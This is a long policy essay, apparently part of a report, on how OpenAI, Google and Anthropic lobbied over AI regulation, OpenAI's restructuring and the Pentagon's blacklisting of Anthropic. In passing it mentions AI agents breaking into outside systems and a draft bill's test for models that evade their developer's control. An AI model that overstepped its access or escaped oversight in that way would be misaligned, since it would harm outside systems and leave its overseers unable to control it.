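By March 2025 Trump was president again and his administration was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan. His January order had made it national policy to "sustain and enhance" America's global dominance in AI. OpenAI (2025) put those words at the top of its submission. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) quoted them as well, and Anthropic (2025) supported the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance". The three companies then asked for different things:

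| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main argument | Beating China | Growth and innovation | National security |
| State AI laws | Federal law should override them | Federal law should override those on frontier models | No request to override them |
| Testing of frontier models | Voluntary, in return for protection from liability | Technical standards developed with industry | Government testing now, compulsory testing if evidence shows critical risks |
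| Chip exports | Strict for China, easier for friendly countries | Lighter burdens on American cloud companies | Tighter, with new controls on Nvidia's H20 |

OpenAI's 15-page document refers to China, its ruling party or its laws more than 30 times and never discusses losing control of AI. OpenAI also cited China in its argument about copyright, warning that if Chinese developers can train on copyrighted works and American ones can't, "the race for AI is effectively over". Newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI over such training. On exports, the company urged the government to think about the "Total Addressable Market", a sales term that here meant every country except China and its few allies.

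Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It also objected that Biden's last export rule put too heavy a burden on American cloud providers, of which Google is one of the largest.

Anthropic expected AI with the abilities of a Nobel laureate in most fields as soon as late 2026 or 2027. It asked the US government to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip, which the administration did a month later. It also asked for a lower limit on the chips that many countries could order without review, then 1,700 Nvidia H100s, worth about $40 million. These restrictions would have cost Nvidia much more than Anthropic. Anthropic also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, which would have helped it directly.

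Writing in Fortune, Meyer (2025) compared the companies' submissions and found very different ideas about regulation and how to thwart China. Just Security, a law and policy site, looked at a wider set of submissions and found that they converged on energy, export controls and overriding state laws. Both descriptions are fair, because the companies used similar language and all needed electricity, but they disagreed about who should be able to restrain them.

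Anthropic asked for much the same in 2025 as Amodei had in 2023, except that it now supported compulsory testing only if further evidence justified it. After the White House published its Action Plan, Anthropic praised the plan's support for data centres but still called for strict export controls and transparency standards.

Fortune (2025) observed that Altman had begged for regulation many times and that OpenAI now wanted protection from state bills. In May 2025 he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had asked another Senate committee to require licences, so a different kind of audience can't explain the reversal. Between the two hearings, the party in power had changed and OpenAI's business had grown.

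By September 2026 Altman had changed his position again. He and Amodei both said that frontier models needed regulation and independent testing before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). Google also moved toward supporting regulation. Tech Policy Press reports that Google's 2026 paper on governance proposes a special regulator for frontier AI and would leave most other harms to existing law. The site objects that Google is helping to decide which harms count as AI problems by proposing this split. These changes followed a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, so new evidence may explain them as well as politics does.

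### Whether talk of a race persuades the public

The "Regulation Sacrifice" that Abiri criticises helps companies only if it persuades voters or elected officials, and there is little experimental evidence that it persuades voters.

In a survey of 2,000 Americans in 2018, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message about AI, a warning about an arms race, an appeal to common humanity, or no message. They asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. The nationalist message made little difference, but the warning about an arms race reduced support for military investment.

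The experiment is old, and its questions were about weapons and cooperation, not safety rules for companies. But it does not support the idea that mentioning a rival is enough to turn the public against caution. Lawmakers may respond differently. Abiri records that supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws told Congress that America would lose to China without it, and the House passed the ban.

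### The state bills

In June 2024, California was considering the strictest AI safety bill in the country, which Google opposed. That month, Walker (2024) wrote for Google in *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* that AI was "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate well".

That bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue a developer whose model caused a catastrophe.

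| Measure | Who backed it, and why | Who fought it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed September 2024) | Musk, on grounds of public safety. Anthropic cautiously, after amendments, because the benefits probably outweighed the costs | OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI said it would slow innovation, drive engineers away and regulate a matter for the federal government |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (removed from a federal bill in July 2025) | Senator Ted Cruz and large technology companies, to avoid conflicting state rules and stay ahead of China | Anthropic, because AI was changing too fast for such a blunt measure |
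| SB 53, California (signed September 2025) | Anthropic, because it would make companies disclose their safety practices | Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it. OpenAI wanted the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |
| RAISE Act, New York (signed December 2025) | Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final version while asking for a federal law | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its allies, who said that state rules would hold back innovation |

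Anthropic's part in SB 1047 was larger than it appeared at the time. In a December 2026 post, Amodei said he had believed Governor Gavin Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of Anthropic's letter proposing amendments and called the governor, according to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese report on the post. The amendments narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, but Newsom still vetoed the bill. Amodei's critics can therefore say that he weakened it, and his supporters that he tried to rescue it.

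SB 53 was easier for companies to accept because it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, which Anthropic and several rivals had already promised to do. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so stricter rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. This is a reasonable defence of starting with disclosure. Because the law began with disclosure, supporting it also cost Anthropic little money, though it probably hurt the company more politically.

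Amodei says Anthropic also helped pass SB 315 in Illinois in 2026, which he considers the strongest state AI law in the country. He says it pushed for bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts that were stronger than California's SB 53. If Anthropic had wanted only a good reputation, it could have stopped its state lobbying after California.

### Election money

The Senate removed the ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of a single light federal standard then put far more money into elections than AI companies had ever spent on lobbying. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000.

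| Group | Main backers | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | $125 million raised in 2025 | Elect candidates who favour light national rules over state laws |
| Meta's political committees | Meta | $65 million committed by February 2026 | Elect state politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Elect candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards |

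Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target and was trying to keep him out of Congress. The group had raised about six times as much in 2025 as Anthropic gave to the other side in February. OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act in December 2025, while its president, Brockman, was one of the group's largest donors. His donations were personal, but they complicate the company's statements.

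Anthropic's $20 million was less than half of one per cent of its 2025 revenue, so the amount is weak evidence of concern for safety. The spending is better evidence that the company was willing to quarrel openly with investors and politicians whose goodwill would have been useful to it.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei said that disclosure alone was no longer enough, because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a model could threaten banks and infrastructure. He proposed regulating frontier models roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Outside evaluators would test every model above a certain size for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks, and the plan would include protections against political favouritism. Anthropic promised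 "substantial financial backing" for the plan.

In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would also require outside evaluation. Anthropic circulated its own text among a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October.

Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluated could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's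 *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out their main objections:

- Evaluators would need no licence and would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted a contest to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".
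- To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm of blocking the model, but the draft did not tell it to consider the harm of allowing the release.
- The draft would override the state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois. It would also prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because it might cause a catastrophe.
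- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode concluded that Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports the same complaint from other advocates. Anthropic had helped pass all three state laws that the draft would override.

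The draft also reversed the burden of proof in Amodei's comparison with aircraft. A manufacturer has to satisfy the aviation regulator that a new aircraft is safe before it carries passengers, whereas under the draft the government would have to satisfy a court that a model was dangerous. The difference matters most when the evidence is uncertain. A model with a 5% chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of 50,000 deaths, a thousand times the draft's threshold of 50, but a judge might well decide that a 5% danger was not imminent.

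Hashim acknowledges that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, with good rules on protecting models from theft and provisions that addressed containment failures and the risks of automated research. Anthropic also had a reason to fear giving officials wide powers. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Courts are a sensible protection against a vindictive official, but a law could let the government block a model first and then give the company a quick appeal. That would protect companies without leaving the model in use while a judge considered the case.

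Anthropic's two defences of the draft are hard to reconcile. In October a spokesperson said that the draft represented the company's published proposals, "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, then said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also said that the text left out some things Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company's opening text influences what legislators will consider, so offering a weak one was a serious mistake even if Anthropic would have accepted a stronger one.

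On 7 December Amodei said congressional offices had asked for the text and his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He took responsibility for the overly broad override of state laws and for letting the text look like a complete bill. He also said he had never read it, because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. If so, readers can't assume that every clause is Anthropic's considered position. But the text reached the people who write the laws, and an unguarded draft may show a company's habits better than a polished essay does.

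### The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often serves the companies it regulates. A company with a lot at stake will work hard to influence a rule, while millions of people who each lose a little will not. Carvão and colleagues point out that this can happen without corruption. Officials may depend on companies for expertise, hire from them, or let them decide which problems to discuss.

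David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". After Amodei's December post, critics online asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and some said he wanted to suppress the free models that compete with his own.

Established companies could welcome a safety law that hurt them, as long as it hurt newcomers more. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a company with $100 million in annual revenue.

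Legislators can keep regulation from shutting small companies out of the market by exempting them. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, and Altman asked the Senate in 2023 to protect smaller companies and open-source projects. Leach considers Altman's appeal to small business rhetoric that helps large companies. He may be right, but exempting small rivals would do little to keep them out of the market.

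The charge is stronger for open models, which anyone can download. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company can withdraw one that runs on its own computers. A regulator with the power to block or reverse a release would therefore have to be stricter with open models before release, and Anthropic would gain customers because its models are closed. The stricter rule could still be right, because a dangerous model is worse if nobody can recall it.

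Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, shares Lennard's view that talk of existential risk is a distraction. The Associated Press, which interviewed her, also said the coming elections and share sales give the companies reason to present themselves as cautious. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and its record since 2023 supports this.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company has suffered for its independence. The Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk after it sought assurances about surveillance and autonomous weapons. In August 2026 a federal court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for some principles, but weaker evidence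 about its stance on safety laws, because it concerned how the armed forces could use Claude.

Sacks and the safety advocates also make opposite accusations against Anthropic. Sacks says it wants heavy rules that would crush its rivals, while the advocates say it offered Congress rules too weak to restrain anyone. The leaked draft fits the advocates' complaint better. It would let evaluators certify themselves and require the government to win in court before acting. These rules would be little obstacle to a newcomer and would mostly protect anyone with a powerful model to release.

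### Which framing predicts each company's positions

The commercial framing predicts Google's positions best. Google openly said it wanted growth, fewer export burdens and a single set of national rules. Meta's spending on state elections also fits this framing.

In 2025 OpenAI talked about security and asked for strict rules abroad and light ones at home, as the security framing predicts. But a company concerned only with China would have had little reason to ask for protection from liability, or to discuss export rules as a way to reach more customers. The commercial framing explains all of these requests and the opposition to SB 1047. It fits less well with the 2026 calls for compulsory testing, unless OpenAI expected those calls to fail or to reassure customers and investors.

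No single framing explains all of Anthropic's positions on regulation. The security framing predicts its demands for chip controls, and the participation argument predicts its support for state laws and for testing that would bind every developer. Neither explains a draft that made dangerous models so hard to block. The best explanation is that the company was protecting its own freedom to act, whether out of commercial interest or distrust of the Trump administration.

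Amodei has said he will personally lobby for strong safeguards in the coming months, both in the states and in Washington. If he backs licensed evaluators and a power to block models without first winning in court, his claim that the October draft was a mistake will be more believable.

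## OpenAI's change from charity to company: what its private records show

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and is now a company that expects to sell shares to the public. Elon Musk's lawsuit over that change released many of the founders' emails and parts of a private journal, so outsiders can compare its leaders' public statements with what they wrote in private.

### A charity to compete with Google

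On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the message, which contains the whole participation argument before OpenAI had a name or any staff. Altman suggested that a nonprofit hold the technology on behalf of the world. In June he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and in November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

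The founders were already worrying about money. Musk told them to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. On launch day, 11 December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI. The next day, each member of the founding team got a $100,000 raise.

Early staff still gave up a lot of money to join. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founders, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory, while OpenAI paid its founding team $275,000 and some Y Combinator stock. People who cared only about money would have gone to Facebook, but those who chose OpenAI might have accepted lower pay to do interesting research as well as to help humanity.

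The founders' private views on openness differed from their public ones. OpenAI said in its tax filing for 2016 that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. But in January of that year its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had told the other founders that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as AI came closer, and that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". They did not keep this entirely secret, since two months later Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying OpenAI might hold back dangerous technology.

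### The quarrel over control

By 2017, OpenAI's research on a video game had convinced the founders that they needed far more computing power. In July of that year, Sutskever estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. As a charity, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from other donors, Fortune (2024) reported. These donations add up to less than 2% of Sutskever's figure.

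Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed in July that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied by proposing a for-profit company from 2018 and, at an unspecified date, a government project. So the security argument was part of the private case for becoming a company well before OpenAI used it in Washington.

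The talks broke down over who would be in charge. Musk wanted 50% to 60% of the shares, the post of chief executive and the right to appoint four of the first seven directors. He said that his initial control would "change quickly" as the board grew to about 16 people. But under his proposed rules, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have blocked new directors and kept him in control of the board.

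On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", even though OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and why he was so keen to be chief executive. They admitted that they had not challenged Musk's control earlier because the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their own decisions. Musk ended the talks and said he would give no more money until they committed to staying.

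In early 2018 Musk proposed making OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company. InformationWeek's *OpenAI Claps Back at Musk Lawsuit, Releases Private Emails* reports that he forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and Electrek quotes his comment that this was "exactly right". Brockman and Sutskever had already said that Tesla's duty to its shareholders conflicted with OpenAI's mission. They refused, and Musk left the board that February.

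### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, stated that the organisation's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. OpenAI said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

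OpenAI promised to give up the race and help a rival, which few companies have done, but it kept the right to decide whether the rival shared its values, how close the rival was to AGI and what form the help would take. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise. A leader who believed the wrong company was in front, as Musk and Altman believed of Google, could have kept the promise without ever having to stop competing.

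OpenAI has not withdrawn the charter, which was still on its website in August 2026, but its newer statements leave the clause out. In April 2026, Altman (2026) published *Our principles*, which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That would slow OpenAI down but keep it in the race, whereas the charter would have taken it out. In June OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that these five principles guide its work.

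Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concludes that the company will no longer step aside for a safer project. Altman's post on the new principles does not say what happened to this commitment, OpenAI's most unusual, so the conclusion is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because Altman promised in the same post to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change.

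### Capped profits, and a board that lost

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company under the charity's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the charity. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and eventually committed about $13 billion. Musk later texted Altman that he was "disturbed to see OpenAI with a $20B valuation" and called it a "bait and switch", according to the exhibits that Tech Emails has indexed.

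On 17 November 2023, the charity's directors used their power over the company to dismiss Altman for not being "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

On paper, the directors had been free to ignore investors. But Microsoft supplied the computers, and many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Money was one reason for the revolt, but many employees also admired Altman, and the directors had barely explained their decision. Still, the directors needed both the staff and the computers to carry on OpenAI's work, and they had no way to keep either.

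In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end the charity's control of the company. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed the rest in October. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* reports that the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and Microsoft held 27%, but that the Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time. The attorneys general also required the directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests on safety and security questions.

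This is more protection than critics of the change usually admit. Its main weakness is that nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have been supervising themselves. The events of 2023 also showed that a legal right to remove executives may achieve little once the company depends on investors and staff who oppose using it.

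### The mission in the tax filings

American charities describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether a charity should keep its tax exemption. Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Tax year | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI will advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", help the world build safe AI and share its plans openly |
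| 2018 | The promise to share plans and capabilities disappears |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will build general-purpose AI and deploy safe AI itself, where before it wanted to help the world do so |
| 2022 | AI should now benefit humanity "safely" |
| 2024 | Only one sentence remains, which says the mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

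Gioino (2026) reports concern that OpenAI will give safety less weight now that it has removed the word from its mission. The 2018 charter already stated the mission in almost the same words as the 2024 tax return, so the change is less sudden than it looks. OpenAI still promises safety elsewhere, including in Altman's principles.

We learn more from the removal of the phrase about financial return. OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 still described it as unconstrained by a need for such returns, four years after it began taking investors' money. For most of that time, the description was at best true of the charity alone. Removing the phrase left the tax authority with one fewer specific claim to hold OpenAI to.

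### Brockman's journal

The most damaging evidence in Musk's case came from the private journal of Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president. In September 2017, during the talks with Musk, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) notes that he wrote the $1 billion line days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit.

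On 6 November Brockman and Altman met Musk and assured him again that OpenAI would stay a charity. Afterwards Brockman wrote that he did not want to say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" he meant a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic. He expected Musk to say they had not been honest about still wanting a for-profit company without him, and he thought Musk would be right. Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

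In the entry, Brockman worried that his commitment to the nonprofit might turn out to be "a lie", which suggests he had some scruples about it. The Next Web reported that he had called the commitment a lie, but his sentence is conditional. The entry also shows that he was seriously considering a for-profit company when Musk had just been told the opposite. OpenAI did not create one until 16 months later.

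Brockman had to read diary entries aloud when he testified on 4 May 2026. Belanger's *OpenAI president Greg Brockman testifies in Musk lawsuit* reports that he called this "very painful" but said he was not ashamed of the entries. Lopatto, reporting from the courtroom, wrote that he connected an entry about it being wrong to "steal" the nonprofit with discussions about removing Musk from the board. Brockman said that he and Sutskever had decided against removing Musk because, although it felt right for the mission, it felt wrong personally. That explains only part of what he wrote, since *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk* (Swift, 2026) reports that he also thought it would be "morally bankrupt" to cut Musk out of the plans for a for-profit company.

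He also testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) recounts that Musk's lawyer asked why Brockman had not given most of it to the Foundation. The question was fair, since Brockman had 30 times the fortune he had once hoped for. But the size of the stake in 2026 is weak evidence of his motives in 2017, when nobody could have counted on it becoming so valuable.

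### What the private writing can prove

In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's journal. The complaint has some merit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a founder who cares mostly about the mission writes something greedy in 1% of journal entries. In 300 entries, the chance of at least one greedy line is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A hostile lawyer who reads all 300 will therefore nearly always find one, so a single line about $1 billion is weak evidence that Brockman cared mainly about money.

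But Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk much the same thing in their email of 20 September, admitting that the hope of a financial return had affected their judgement. They had no reason to invent a confession that made them look bad to their largest donor. Together, the journal and the email are good evidence that money influenced them.

Refusing Musk's terms fits both devotion to the mission and a financial motive. The refusal risked the loss of his funding, which suggests devotion, but Brockman's journal gives a financial reason to refuse as well as a reason of principle. In *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, Ruwitch (2026) reports that Altman told the court the founders felt no single person should control AGI. The emails support this, but they also show that his colleagues had doubts about his own wish to lead.

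Little in the emails suggests that the mission was a pretence. The founders discussed the danger of a sudden jump in AI capability among themselves, years before they had a product to sell. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit. Brockman was trying to keep Musk as a donor, and he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", so this email is weaker evidence of sincerity than the earlier discussions.

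Musk's motives look just as mixed. He feared DeepMind enough to write that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he gave OpenAI about $38 million. But he was willing to turn the charity into a company if he controlled it, or to attach it to Tesla. His objection in court that nobody may turn a charity into a business would have applied to his own proposals, though those proposals would not excuse the others if they misled him.

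### What the court decided

Musk asked the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and make the defendants pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's charity. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury decided unanimously in less than two hours that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The jurors found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans by 2021, and he had three years to sue (Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026)), but he did not file until 2024.

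The jurors answered only the questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so they did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise or enriched themselves improperly. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge suggested that Musk would struggle on appeal, because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026). News outlets had reported no ruling on an appeal by early December.

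Musk might have lost on the merits too. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law whom Roytburg interviewed, said that donors generally cannot sue when a charity changes course, and that charities may own profitable companies. Musk would have needed to show that someone deceived him when he gave the money. Most of the journal entries that helped him concern what he was told in late 2017, after he had given much of it.

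### Whether the mission needed the money

In its defence, OpenAI says it could not have pursued its mission as an ordinary charity, because advanced AI costs far more than donors would give (Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Two statements from 2018 support this. In January, Brockman reported that potential backers had some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". In December, Musk himself told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

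The defence depends on OpenAI having had to build AGI itself. Its charter said that OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI. A smaller charity could have worked on safety methods and published them for Google and everyone else to use. A later passage of the charter rejected that course, saying that policy and safety advocacy would be "insufficient" without a place at the cutting edge. So OpenAI needed investors only if that argument was right, and the founders had accepted it in 2015, before they knew how much staying at the cutting edge would cost.

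The need for capital is also a good reason for creating the 2019 company, which kept the charity in control and limited what investors could earn, but it explains the later restructuring, which removed those limits, less well. By 2025, OpenAI had made itself dependent on sums that only investors who demanded more could supply. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made part of a planned investment of tens of billions of dollars conditional on the restructuring. OpenAI has since raised $122 billion, according to The Next Web.

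Altman had foreseen part of the problem. In June 2015 he wanted the researchers to have a financial stake that was "uncorrelated to what they build", so OpenAI first offered them shares in Y Combinator's start-ups. The company of 2019 instead gave staff a stake in OpenAI itself, which created the kind of conflict of interest that the charter had promised to minimise. If a long pause for safety reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth, Brockman would lose about $3 billion, and thousands of colleagues would lose smaller sums that matter more to them.

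The founders could make these changes without abandoning the mission. They needed computers to keep up with Google, investors to pay for the computers, and shares to keep researchers whom richer companies wanted to hire. Each step was a reasonable response to the one before, and each gave more people a financial reason to oppose stopping. A founder who had refused might have kept the charity as it was in 2015, but would probably not be running a frontier developer today.

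## Decisions in which the motives conflicted

OpenAI's founders could usually believe that their mission and their financial motives required the same next step. In several decisions since 2024, AI companies have had to choose between their stated reasons for building AI, and have sometimes had to give up money, slow down or abandon a promise.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person involved.

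That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, gave a different reason for each refusal. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law would not protect Americans enough, because the government can already buy records of their movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. On weapons, he said only that today's models are too unreliable and lack proper oversight. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to help make them reliable.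 He therefore objected to surveillance on principle, whereas better models and controls could remove his objection to the weapons.

The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The underlying dispute was about who sets the limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier the armed forces depend on should not control lawful military uses. This is a fair concern, since Amodei, unlike a president, cannot be voted out. But the Pentagon was free to buy from another company, and Amodei had offered to help it switch.

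### The blacklisting

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for hostile suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated Claude as essential to it. He refused on 26 February.

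At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, although it also allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic and OpenAI both said they opposed the same two uses, but in a message to staff that soon leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". Anthropic later published his apology for the message.

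### Two courts and two accounts of the government's motive

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product to deny its function |
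| Whether bad intent is necessary | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the narrower law. The two courts disagreed, however, about the government's motive, even though they were looking at largely the same events.

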